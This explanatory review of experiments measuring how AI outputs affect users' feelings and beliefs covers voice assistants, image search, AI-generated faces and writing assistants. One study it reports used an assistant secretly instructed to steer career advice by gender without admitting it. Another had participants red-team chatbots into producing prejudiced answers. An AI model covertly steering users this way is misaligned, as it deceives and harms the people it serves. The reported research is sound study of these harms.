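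Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. When it made errors, 77% felt frustrated, 52% felt angry, and 20% said that their race came to mind. But the team recruited only people who thought such errors happened because of the way they spoke, and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether white users would have felt just as frustrated.

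*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) tested this in an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white adults in the United States who regularly used voice technology. Participants joined a video call and spoke to what they thought was a new voice assistant, asking it for the news, the weather, a song and so on. In fact, a researcher chose every reply and played it in a computer-generated voice.

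Half the participants, chosen at random, got an assistant that failed on five of its 14 replies. For example, it played a song by Adele instead of Lionel Richie and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The others got an assistant that failed on one of its 14 replies. Everyone then completed the PANAS, the Rosenberg and collective self-esteem scales, and a self-consciousness scale with statements such as "Right now, I am concerned about the way I present myself".

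Black participants who got the error-prone assistant were more self-conscious than Black participants who got the better one. They also had less positive affect, lower individual and collective self-esteem, and a lower opinion of the assistant. The errors made little difference to white participants on most measures. Their individual self-esteem seemed to suffer too, but significantly less than that of Black participants. Wenzel et al. had also predicted more negative affect, especially anxiety, among Black participants, but do not list this in their summary of the results.

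Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the errors probably caused the differences among Black participants. It is less clear why the errors affected white participants less. Wenzel hypothesizes that Black people experience miscommunication and racism more often and that the effects build up, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*. This is plausible, but because race can't be randomly assigned, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

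The difference between the two assistants' error rates was also larger than the one users normally face. The researchers set the low rate below what white Americans typically experience. They based the high rate on earlier findings about the share of words such systems get wrong for Black speakers, which differs from the share of requests that fail. One misrecognized word may leave the answer unaffected or make the assistant play the wrong song.

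Poor service, rather than a stereotype, harmed the Black participants here. The assistant made no claims about Black people, and it made the same scripted errors with everyone. The result shows that a short encounter with a machine can change how people regard themselves, at least briefly, but not that reading a stereotyped answer would have the same effect. Under the mental-state definition, the loss of self-esteem could still count as representational harm if it came from participants feeling that the assistant was not made for people like them, even though an auditor would find no stereotyping in its replies.

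### Reading stereotypes about one's own university

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Sieun Kim and colleagues gave psychological scales to 20 people who had attended low-prestige Korean universities. Participants completed the scales before and after a 45-minute session in which they tried to make chatbots produce prejudiced answers about people like them. They produced an average of 2.6 answers that they judged harmful.

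The team used Korean versions of the PANAS and of the individual and collective self-esteem scales. They reworded the stigma consciousness questionnaire to ask about universities, for example whether graduates from Seoul see the others as equals. Participants also rated their distress from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Direction of change | t | Cohen's d | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Up | 4.81 | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
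| Negative affect | Up | 4.45 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Up | 3.17 | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Down | 2.10 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive affect | No significant change | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Cohen's d expresses the size of a change without using the units of the scale. For scores from before and after, it is the average change, M, divided by the standard deviation of the changes, S. The t statistic divides M by its standard error instead, which is S/√n for n people:

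d = M / S and t = M / (S / √n), so d = t / √n

For distress, d is 4.81 / √20 ≈ 1.08. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 86% of similar people would report more distress after the session than before. For collective self-esteem, d is 2.10 / √20 ≈ 0.47, and about 68% would score lower afterwards.

A d of 1.08 means that the average rise in distress was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the changes. That is 10.8 points if the standard deviation is 10, but 32.4 points if it is 30, so readers also need the average scores to know how upset people were. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, notes that researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but that these labels are arbitrary.

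We also cannot compare this d directly with one from a study of two separate groups, where the divisor is the spread of people's scores rather than of their changes. In Wenzel et al.'s experiment, Black participants' ratings of the two assistants differed by a d of about 0.96. If the scores in Kim and colleagues' study were equally spread out before and after, we can convert their figure to that kind of d by multiplying it by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the before and after scores. For distress, this gives 1.08 if r is 0.5, but only 0.68 if r is 0.8.

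#### What the study can support

The study does not show that stereotypes lower people's opinion of their group but leave their opinion of themselves intact. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.47 either side of each d. For individual self-esteem, it runs from a rise of 0.20 to a fall of 0.74, so individual self-esteem may have fallen as much as collective self-esteem did.

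The fall in collective self-esteem is uncertain because its interval only just excludes zero. Testing six scores also makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by six, giving about 0.8%. The changes in distress, negative affect and stigma consciousness are still significant at that threshold, but the change in collective self-esteem is not.

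Without a control group, we also cannot tell how much of the distress came from the stereotypes. Participants rated the effort the task took at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found it more frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative affect. A control group could have tried equally hard to make a chatbot break some unrelated rule. Participants also knew what the study was about, and may have reported distress partly because they thought the researchers expected it.

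The sample was small and unusual. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the team chose 20 after asking about bad experiences with the stereotype and excluding people who showed signs of trauma. Eighteen of the 20 said the stereotype caused them at least some discomfort. Graduates who rarely think about it might react less strongly, while the people excluded might have reacted more strongly. A company therefore can't use the averages to predict how its Korean users in general would respond.

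The task also differs from ordinary use because participants spend 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult them. Someone who tries to provoke an insult expects it and can attribute it to the machine or to her own request. The same insult might hurt more if it appeared unexpectedly in career advice, though most career advice will contain nothing so blatant.

Even so, the study gives good reason to take the risk seriously. Five participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They reported feelings such as shame, a pounding heart, and a sense that their future might not turn out well. These reactions would matter even if a better experiment found a small average effect.

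### When the chatbot fills in the questionnaire

Researchers sometimes give psychological scales to chatbots instead of people. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stereotypically Yours* to study AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They told three models to answer one questionnaire about aggression and another about submissive behaviour as if they were people of various races, genders, incomes and ages.

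All three models made Asian men more submissive than otherwise similar white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. The results for aggression varied by model. Ministral-14B gave Indigenous men scores 32.5 points higher than those it gave white men, on a scale from 29 to 145, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference.

These scores measure how a model portrays a group, so they belong with measures of stereotyping in outputs. The developers validated the questionnaires to measure respondents' own tendencies, but a model's answers show how it predicts an Asian man would fill in the form. Researchers would have to test separately whether a companion with a high score also gives in more often in conversation. The answers were also not always stable. For aggression in Qwen 3.5-9B, only a third of the variation came from differences between personas, and the rest from differences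 between repeated runs.

The team also interviewed 12 people who used AI companions and had them try two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to express the race the user chose and the other instructed to have no race. Most preferred the second version, and some even thought it expressed the chosen race better. One participant described the first version's references to race as "forced".

Interviews like these can show what users notice and dislike, but not whether a submissive Asian companion changes how Asian users see themselves. To find out, researchers could randomly assign Asian American users to one of the two versions for a month and measure their collective self-esteem before and after, using scale items that name Asian Americans.

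### From a low score to a harm

Chien and Danks distinguish low self-esteem from the anxiety or depression that can follow, and for this reason they recommend before-and-after questions. These questions can show that self-esteem has changed, but not that the change led to further harm.

Whether a higher score counts as harm depends on the scale. Distress is unpleasant in itself, so a rise in distress counts as experiential harm, which is a negative feeling that a person reports when they encounter an output. Researchers have measured the same kind of harm in photo searches. A rise in stigma consciousness, the expectation of prejudice, is harder to judge. A graduate who expects prejudice might avoid a hostile employer, but she might also fail to apply to a fair one. A higher score could therefore be good or bad for her, and a team that reports it as harm should explain why.

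How long a change lasts also matters. Wenzel et al. and Kim and colleagues both measured people straight after the session. None of Kim's participants reported lasting distress, although the team offered free counselling for a week afterwards. That is mildly reassuring, but people may not volunteer such information. Wenzel et al. began a field study that would repeat many of their scales over time and add measures of depression and anxiety. A team with less money could at least repeat its main scale after a week and again after a month.

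## Testing whether AI outputs change beliefs and choices

Questionnaires about distress and self-esteem measure how people feel about themselves, so they can miss changes in how people see others. For example, a stereotype can lead someone to think of engineering as a man's job without making them uncomfortable. A measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the group portrayed is a pragmatic harm. People often don't notice that a system has influenced them, so asking them is a poor way to detect this harm. Researchers instead control what people see and compare what they believe or choose afterwards.

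### How an exposure experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether pictures of male engineers strengthen the belief that engineers are men. They randomly assign participants to see biased pictures (nearly all men), neutral material (such as pictures of bridges) or counter-stereotypical pictures (mostly women). Everyone then answers the same questions.

Random assignment makes earlier prejudice an unlikely explanation for a clear difference between the groups' answers. As in the plan for the soccer study, the neutral group helps researchers tell whether the biased pictures strengthened the stereotype or the counter-stereotypical ones weakened it. Choosing the neutral material takes care, because people who look at pictures of bridges have not been thinking about engineers, and that alone might affect their answers.

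The simplest outcome to measure is an explicit rating, such as an estimate of the percentage of engineers who are men. It is easy to interpret, but participants may guess the purpose of the study and adjust their answers. Researchers can also ask participants to choose which of two candidates to hire, for example. This is closer to real behaviour, though in most experiments the hiring decision is hypothetical.

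#### The implicit association test

The implicit association test (IAT) is meant to detect associations that people do not report. In a version about gender and science, words such as "uncle", "daughter", "physics" and "poetry" appear one at a time, and participants sort them as fast as they can with two keys. In some rounds, male words share a key with science words, and female words share a key with liberal arts words. In other rounds, the pairings are swapped.

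Someone who associates men with science should be faster when those two share a key. The D score divides the difference in average speed by the standard deviation of that person's response times:

D = (average time with women and science paired − average time with men and science paired) / standard deviation

If the averages are 780 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 200, D is 80 / 200 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no difference.

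Psychologists disagree about what the score means. A woman might pair men with science quickly because she knows the stereotype well, perhaps from having suffered from it, without believing it. The same person can also get quite different scores on different days, so the test is more informative about the average of a large group than about any individual. A change in D is evidence of a change in how readily ideas come to mind, but separate evidence is needed to show that people's beliefs or conduct have changed.

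### Search results

Some of the earliest experiments were about image search. According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, a 2015 study by Kay found that search results could shift people's estimates of the share of men and women in an occupation by about 7%.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for images of a "person" in the main languages of different countries. The results were more male-dominated in countries with more gender inequality. In experiments with 395 people, they then showed participants sets of pictures with the gender balance of search results from either high-inequality or low-inequality countries.

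Participants started with male-biased assumptions about the professions in the study. Those who saw the low-inequality pictures reversed these assumptions, while those who saw the high-inequality pictures kept them, The Hill reported. When choosing between a man and a woman to hire for each profession, participants were more likely to choose the woman after seeing the low-inequality pictures, according to the World Economic Forum (2022).

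The pictures affected a choice as well as an opinion, but most of the change in beliefs seems to have come from the more balanced pictures. This supports the idea that more balanced search results would weaken a stereotype. It is weaker evidence that the existing results make people more prejudiced than they already are, although results that sustain a false belief could still do harm.

#### Searching for pictures or text

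For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited a nationally representative US sample of 450 people, of whom 423 finished. Each participant searched for 22 occupations from a list of 54, which included mathematician, poet and nurse practitioner.

One group found and uploaded pictures from Google Images, and another did the same with written descriptions from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated the gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They took the science and liberal arts IAT at the end and again three days later.

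The main outcome was the strength of the association regardless of its direction, so ratings of −0.5 and 0.5 counted as equally strong. The table gives the average differences between groups.

| Comparison | Strength of explicit rating | D score straight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures against control | 0.06 higher | 0.11 higher (p = 0.005) |
| Pictures against text | 0.06 higher | 0.05 higher (p = 0.09) |
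| Text against control | No significant difference (0.001) | No significant difference (0.06) |

A difference of 0.06 is small. If we read 0 as half men and 1 as all men, it is like moving from 70% men to 73%. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group, or 66% women compared with 81% on the same reading.

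The control group makes it unlikely that the ratings grew stronger merely because people spent half an hour searching and rating, and the text group makes it unlikely that looking up occupations was enough. However, the uploaded pictures were also much more gendered than the text. A photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's gender, while a news story can leave it out. People who uploaded gendered pictures still gave stronger ratings than people who uploaded gendered text about the same occupations (0.41 against 0.35), which suggests that pictures have an effect beyond being gendered more often. This comparison is less secure than the ones in the table because the researchers did not assign anyone to a gendered item.

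The explicit ratings also call for some caution because the tests compared averages for the 54 occupations. If the picture group happened to have more people who tend to choose the ends of a scale, all 54 averages would rise together, and this one difference between the groups would count as 54 pieces of evidence. An earlier experiment by the same team, with nearly the same design but no control group, gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

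Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT results "suggestive" because the scores were less stable across their two experiments than the explicit ratings. Three days later, the picture group still had significantly higher scores than the control group, while the text group did not. This is evidence that the pictures had a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that their effect was more lasting than that of text, since two differences of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The repeat test also measured speed of association, so it doesn't show whether people's stated beliefs had returned to normal by then.

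#### Beliefs about age

A belief about who works in an occupation can become stronger and more accurate at the same time, which makes it hard to call the change a harm. Age is a better test in this respect. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found no systematic age difference between working men and women in the US census, although online pictures consistently show women as younger. If such pictures lead people to think that working women are younger than working men, the pictures have misled them.

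Of the 500 people recruited for the experiment, 459 finished. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded them and estimated the average age of people in each occupation. The control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things before making the same estimates.

Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, the first group guessed 1.75 years lower and the second guessed 0.64 years higher. Those differences add up to about 2.4 years, so the 5.46 must come from a different calculation. I would treat 2.4 years as the more cautious estimate.

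Even that figure may not measure the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which ones to upload. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women might have picked a picture of a young woman and then given a low age. The study randomly assigned who searched for occupations, but not whether they saw a man or a woman. A better design would randomly assign each person a picture of a man or a woman.

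Guilbeault and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking control participants which gender was most common in each occupation. Those who said women guessed an age 2.15 years lower than those who said men. Among participants who had uploaded pictures, the gap between those who uploaded pictures of women and those who uploaded pictures of men was 0.84 years wider. This suggests that pictures add to an existing belief, though it compares one group's choice of picture with the other group's opinion.

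The paper also concludes that searching for pictures amplifies bias in hiring preferences. Its main evidence is that people in the control group, who had seen no pictures of the occupations, recommended younger hiring ages for occupations they associated with women. This shows that beliefs about gender and hiring age are correlated, but not that image search changes whom people would hire.

### Pictures made by AI

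Search results are mostly material that people have published, so users have some reason to treat them as evidence about the world. A generated picture of a doctor shows no particular person, so one might expect people to discount it, at least if they know it was generated.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants saw six faces, described each one and then estimated a percentage. Some saw a stereotyped set from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, while others saw a more varied set from versions the team had modified. The team told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

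| Faces shown | Estimate requested | After the stereotyped set | After the varied set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists, either all white or one from each of six racial groups | Percentage in the US who are white | No significant change | Lower |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or half women | Percentage in the US who are men | Higher | Lower |
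| Middle Eastern men, either all bearded or with varied facial hair | Percentage with beards | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women, either all with head coverings or half without | Percentage who wear head coverings | Higher | Lower |

The changes are relative to people who saw no pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues give the sizes of the changes in a chart but not in the text, so the direction is easier to cite than the amount.

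Comparing the two sets of pictures is quite a strong test, because both groups saw six generated faces and answered the same questions about them. The comparison with people who saw no pictures is weaker. In the second experiment, only the participants who saw pictures had to write down the gender of six people just before the researchers asked what percentage were men. This drew their attention to gender, and some may have worked out what the study was about.

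The experiments found no significant difference between pictures labelled as AI and pictures labelled as an artist's, so knowing that a machine had produced a stereotype did not lead people to ignore it. An artist's picture is also invented, so the experiments do not show whether people would give more weight to real photographs.

Lower estimates, which AlDahoul and colleagues describe as less biased, may be less accurate. Suppose 75% of the people in a profession are white, and participants guess 70% without seeing pictures. If a set of faces in which only one in six is white lowers their guess to 60%, the pictures have made them less accurate. An auditor who wants to call this a benefit needs a reason other than accuracy, such as encouraging people to imagine a wider range of candidates.

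#### Choosing a financial manager

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment with 100 people that measured choices instead of estimates. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of these pictures. Participants then made the choices again. Another group saw fractals (abstract patterns) instead of the managers.

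| Group | White man chosen before | White man chosen after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saw AI pictures of managers | 32.36% | 38.20% | 5.84 points up |
| Saw fractals | 28.42% | 27.28% | 1.14 points down |

The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13. Cohen's d is 0.46.

The fractals rule out the explanation that people drift towards white men when they repeat the task. Participants also couldn't have chosen faces they recognised from the pictures, because the photographs in the choice task came from a different source. But they knew that the pictures they had just seen showed financial managers, and they were asked who was likely to be one. Some may have treated the pictures as evidence about the answer, or thought the researchers wanted them to. Replacing the fractals with a balanced set of AI-generated pictures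 of managers would be a better test, since both groups would then have equal reason to think the pictures mattered.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People also use chatbots to write about others, for example in references and appraisals. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's bias carries over into such writing. In the study, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for a fictional student, based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns.

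The team randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants used the model Llama 3.3 70B. The biased one had hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without admitting it. The students worked in a lab, where they couldn't consult another chatbot, and learned the study's purpose only afterwards.

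A job counted as stereotypical if more than 60% of US workers in it had the same gender as the person in the biography. The odds are the number of essays that named such a job divided by the number that did not.

| Group | Essays naming a stereotypical job | Share | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 18 of 40 | 45.0% | 18 / 22 = 0.82 |
| Neutral assistant | 16 of 41 | 39.0% | 16 / 25 = 0.64 |
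| Biased assistant | 30 of 42 | 71.4% | 30 / 12 = 2.50 |

An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For the biased assistant against the neutral one, it is

2.50 / 0.64 ≈ 3.9

Against writing without AI, it is 2.50 / 0.82 ≈ 3.1. Both differences are statistically significant.

#### Reading an odds ratio

Students with the biased assistant were about 1.8 times as likely to name a stereotypical job (71.4% / 39.0%), although the odds ratio was 3.9. Hossain and colleagues describe the odds correctly in their results but write "nearly four times more likely" in their discussion. This mistake is common, and it matters little when an outcome is rare. If the shares were 2% and 0.5%, the odds ratio would be 4.1 and the ratio of the shares would be 4.

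The odds ratio is still useful because it describes the same difference whichever outcome is counted. If the team had counted essays without a stereotypical job, the odds ratio would simply have been inverted to 1 / 3.9. A ratio of shares can suggest a different effect size when the outcome is switched. Students with the neutral assistant were 61.0 / 28.6 ≈ 2.1 times as likely to avoid a stereotypical job, which sounds like a bigger effect than 1.8.

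The difference in shares, which most readers will find easiest to understand, is 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 53. The interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.6 to 9.8. The study gives good evidence of an effect but only a rough estimate of its size.

#### What the assistant changed

The effect was much larger in essays about women. With the biased assistant, 70% of these essays named a typically female job, compared with 15% with the neutral assistant. The share of essays about men that named a typically male job was 74% with the biased assistant and 62% with the neutral one.

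The neutral assistant was itself slanted towards typically male jobs. Sixty per cent of the essays written with it about women named one, nearly the same share as for men. An assistant that recommends engineering to everyone would get a low stereotyping score for women and a high one for men, so its combined score would look moderate. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping below its usual level, but the difference between 39.0% and 45.0% could easily be due to chance.

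The team also used an automatic classifier to count agentic sentences, which present someone as independent or ambitious. In essays written without AI, 75% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 63% of those about women. With the biased assistant, the figures were 72% and 48%. This gap between men and women was clearly wider than with the neutral assistant. It was also about 12 percentage points wider than without AI, but that difference is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval, which I calculated from the published averages, runs from about −2 to 27.

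None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions. They also rated the assistant's influence on their career choice slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant did. Asking users would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The comparison with the neutral assistant shows that AI help in general did not produce the stereotypes, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the students did. But the bias was deliberate and strong, so the experiment shows what can happen with a badly designed assistant and doesn't establish what usually happens with an ordinary one. An earlier study of AI help with German peer reviews, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found no bias in the students' writing, but its assistant had shown no measurable bias to pass on.

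### Copying from the screen or learning from it

The essays don't establish Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that students can unknowingly "internalize" stereotypes from an assistant, because the students wrote them while the assistant was still making suggestions. When the assistants wrote career plans on their own, the biased one named stereotypical jobs in 74.0% of them, close to the 71.4% for students who used it, and the neutral one did so in 35.1%, close to its students' 39.0%. One would expect these similar rates if many students accepted the suggestions. A student could accept a suggestion of nursing because she was in a hurry, without changing her views about women.

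Copied text could still harm the woman it describes if it were used as a real reference, whatever its writer believed. Under the mental-state definition, though, this is representational harm only if the writer has changed her mind or the text changes someone else's. Researchers could test for a change in the writer by then asking her to write about another person without the assistant.

Glickman and Sharot more carefully separated copying from learning, using tasks unrelated to social groups. In one task, people glanced at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad. The first 50 participants called 53% of the sets sad, a slight bias. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

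A new group of 50 people then did the task with the classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their mind. The researchers analysed the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's, so participants could not have copied it on that trial. Participants had called 49.9% of sets sad when working alone. With the classifier, this rose to 56.3% on average and to 61.4% in the last of six rounds. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, showed no significant change.

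The classifier magnified the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it correct labels but changed 3% of them to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they gave it random labels with the same 3% bias, it classified every set as sad. The random labels contained no useful pattern to learn, so the best way to match them was to always choose the more common answer. A system trained on inconsistent human judgements could therefore exaggerate a prejudice that is barely visible in any one person.

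Participants also changed their minds more often when they knew the answers came from an AI classifier (33% of disagreements) than when the researchers told them the answers came from another person (17%). AlDahoul and colleagues found no such effect of labels on pictures, perhaps because people consider how reliable a source is when it gives them an answer, but not when they glance at a face.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, again before seeing the algorithm's estimate. In a version with 50 people, an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points led them to overestimate by about 5. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The 120 participants in the main version thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally.

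These tasks show that people can pick up a machine's bias and apply it to new cases, but Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts after the interaction ends. Someone who overestimates in the dot task may only be adjusting to a machine she thinks is more accurate, and could stop once it is gone. The tasks also involve no stereotype that people might have reasons to resist. In the photo-search experiment described in the next section, stereotypical errors did not measurably change beliefs.

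A convincing test of lasting change would randomly assign participants to see different pictures or text, then wait at least several days and ask them about the same group in a seemingly unrelated survey. The survey would use new examples and not show the AI system. Of the experiments here, only the 2024 picture-search experiment included a delayed test, an IAT after three days. Trials lasting weeks, discussed in a later section, could also show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or people get used to it.

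## One study from start to finish: gender stereotypes in photo search

An AI system's mistakes can upset people or change what they believe, and either effect can occur without the other. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, looked for both effects in the search feature of a phone's photo album. A user types "oven", and the software returns the pictures in which it detects an oven. Some of those pictures contain no oven, and if these mistaken results tend to show women, they repeat a stereotype.

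This final version appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Wang and colleagues had presented a draft, *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors*, in 2023 and posted a preprint in February 2024. The 2023 draft breaks down some results that the final version gives only as averages, and a few of these details affect how convincing the conclusions are.

The distinction between experiential and pragmatic harm comes from this study. Wang and colleagues compare experiential harm to the effect of microaggressions, small slights that are easy to dismiss as accidents but add up. According to the draft, they at first considered only pragmatic harm because they wanted an "objective" measure. They later saw this as an example of how people often discount emotion, especially women's.

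### Which associations are stereotypes?

Researchers had often relied on their own intuition to decide which errors were stereotypical. One earlier paper, for example, raised concerns about a model that wrongly linked women with knives, forks and spoons, and men with keyboards and computer mice.

Wang and colleagues instead asked 80 people in the United States, half of them women, about the 80 objects in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each person judged 20 objects, so about 20 people judged each object. For each object, they said whether American society associates it with men, women, both or neither. The question was about society because people can know a stereotype without believing it.

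More than half of the people asked marked 13 of the objects as stereotypes, including handbags and wine glasses for women, and ties and trucks for men. Nobody marked 18 of the others, including the keyboard.

The count depends on how researchers ask. When the team put the question to 120 new people about the 600 objects in a larger collection, Open Images, 249 objects (42%) passed the same threshold, compared with 16% for COCO. The objects were different, but the draft suggests another reason for the gap. The first survey required people to answer follow-up questions about each object they marked, while marking an object in the second took no extra work. The result is also noisy because only ten people judged each Open Images object. An object that 40% of Americans would mark has about a 17% chance of being marked by more than half of a group of ten.

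Statistics from the photographs are a poor substitute for asking people which objects they associate with each gender. One common measure of "bias amplification" checks whether a model exaggerates links between objects and genders in its training data. Ovens and wine glasses counted as biased towards men under this measure, but participants associated both with women. A developer who tried to improve that score could therefore make the model wrongly detect more ovens in pictures of women.

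Language models are not a safe substitute either. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 247 people rate how harmful various associations in AI-written stories were, and found that models had systematic blind spots when judging the same associations. But human ratings can also be steered. The survey's instructions, reproduced in *StereoTales* (2026), included examples already described as benign or possibly harmful.

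### Why people thought they were harmful

In the COCO survey, participants who marked an object also explained why it was a stereotype and why they thought it was harmful or not. Many repeated that it was a stereotype. In 40% of the other explanations of harm, participants said the stereotype shuts people out of something, as in "it makes it looked down upon if a man cooks dinner". In another 26%, they said it confines people to a role, and in 13%, they said it implies a bad trait, such as vanity.

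People who agreed that an object was a stereotype often disagreed about the reason. For cats and women, they mentioned the "cat lady", women's supposed preference for cats over dogs, and the use of "kitten" for a woman. These reasons imply different insults, or none, so a yes-or-no label loses a lot of information. The percentages are rough because one researcher sorted all the answers and nobody checked whether a second person would sort them the same way.

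When women said which gender the stereotype harmed, they named women 79% of the time (confidence interval 67% to 88%), while men named women 67% of the time (51% to 80%). With intervals this wide, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Do the errors change beliefs?

To test for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues chose one association that participants had rated as very harmful (women and ovens) and one they had rated as much less harmful (women and hair dryers). They randomly assigned 600 people, half of them women, to one of three kinds of error. Half of each group saw the oven version, as in the table, and the other half saw a hair dryer version with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

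| Kind of error | Search word | People in the wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype-reinforcing | Oven | Women |
| Stereotype-violating | Oven | Men |
| Stereotype-neutral | Bowl | Women |

Participants imagined they were searching their own album. The page showed eight photographs. Five were correct results, and three were real mistakes by an image-recognition model.

The neutral page used the same eight photographs as the reinforcing one. The researchers had picked correct results that contained both an oven and a bowl, so they only had to change the search word. A difference between these two arms could not come from the women's clothes or expressions, but it could come from thinking about ovens. The violating page addressed this by keeping the word "oven" and replacing the three women with men. Its drawback, which the neutral page avoided, is that the pictures of men might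 weaken the stereotype.

After describing the page, participants wrote tags and captions for other pictures, as online workers often do to produce training data. They then looked at the page again and answered questions about who uses ovens and bowls, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. Other questions covered their feelings towards women, such as respect or pity, and their benevolent sexism, which flatters women while treating them as needing protection.

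The team tested many outcomes, so it used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. If only one of ten tests gives a low p-value, that value has to be below 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. After the correction, none of the differences the team had predicted was significant.

#### What the null result leaves open

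Wang and colleagues write that beliefs, attitudes and behaviour were stable before and after exposure. But nobody answered the questions beforehand, so the experiment shows only that the three arms gave similar answers afterwards.

The study could also have missed a small effect. With 200 people in each arm, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance after correcting for multiple tests. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, it would need about 1,570 people per arm. When earlier image-search experiments found changes in belief, the changes were mostly small.

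The team's scoring of one question made some effects harder to see. Participants rated who uses ovens and who uses bowls, from −10 (mostly men) to 10 (mostly women), and the team added the two ratings. If the oven page moved people's rating for ovens one point towards women, and the bowl page did the same for bowls, the total would rise by one point in both arms, and comparing them would show no difference. This comparison can detect only whether stereotypical errors change beliefs more than neutral ones do. The comparison with the violating page does not have this problem, and the team found no significant effect there either.

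Another reason for caution is that the page labelled every wrong result "Not in image". Participants who saw a woman in the search results for ovens could also see from the label that the picture had no oven in it, so it gave them no reason to think that women use ovens more than men do. An ordinary photo album has no such labels, although its owner would probably notice the mistake.

The researchers suspect that the harm is too diffuse and slow to show up after one brief exposure. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with no harm of this kind. Another possibility is that people may already hold the stereotype so firmly that a little more exposure makes no difference. In a 2025 paper, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues report three experiments in which 1,881 people looked at AI-generated pictures and then took an implicit association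 test about men and brilliance. Stereotypical pictures of occupations did not strengthen the association compared with pictures of things like books and phones, but counter-stereotypical ones weakened it. An experiment that tests only whether stereotypes get stronger could therefore wrongly suggest that pictures have no influence.

### Do the errors upset people?

To measure experiential harm, Wang and colleagues described the errors to 100 other people and asked them to rate how personally harmful they found each one, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They added two stereotypes about men, involving baseball gloves and neckties, and used benches and cups as the neutral objects.

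Every participant rated all three kinds of error. This removes a lot of noise, because someone who gives high ratings to everything does so for each kind. But it also lets participants compare the errors and guess what the researchers are interested in.

The results are regression coefficients, written b. In the simplest case, the model is

rating = a + b × reinforcing

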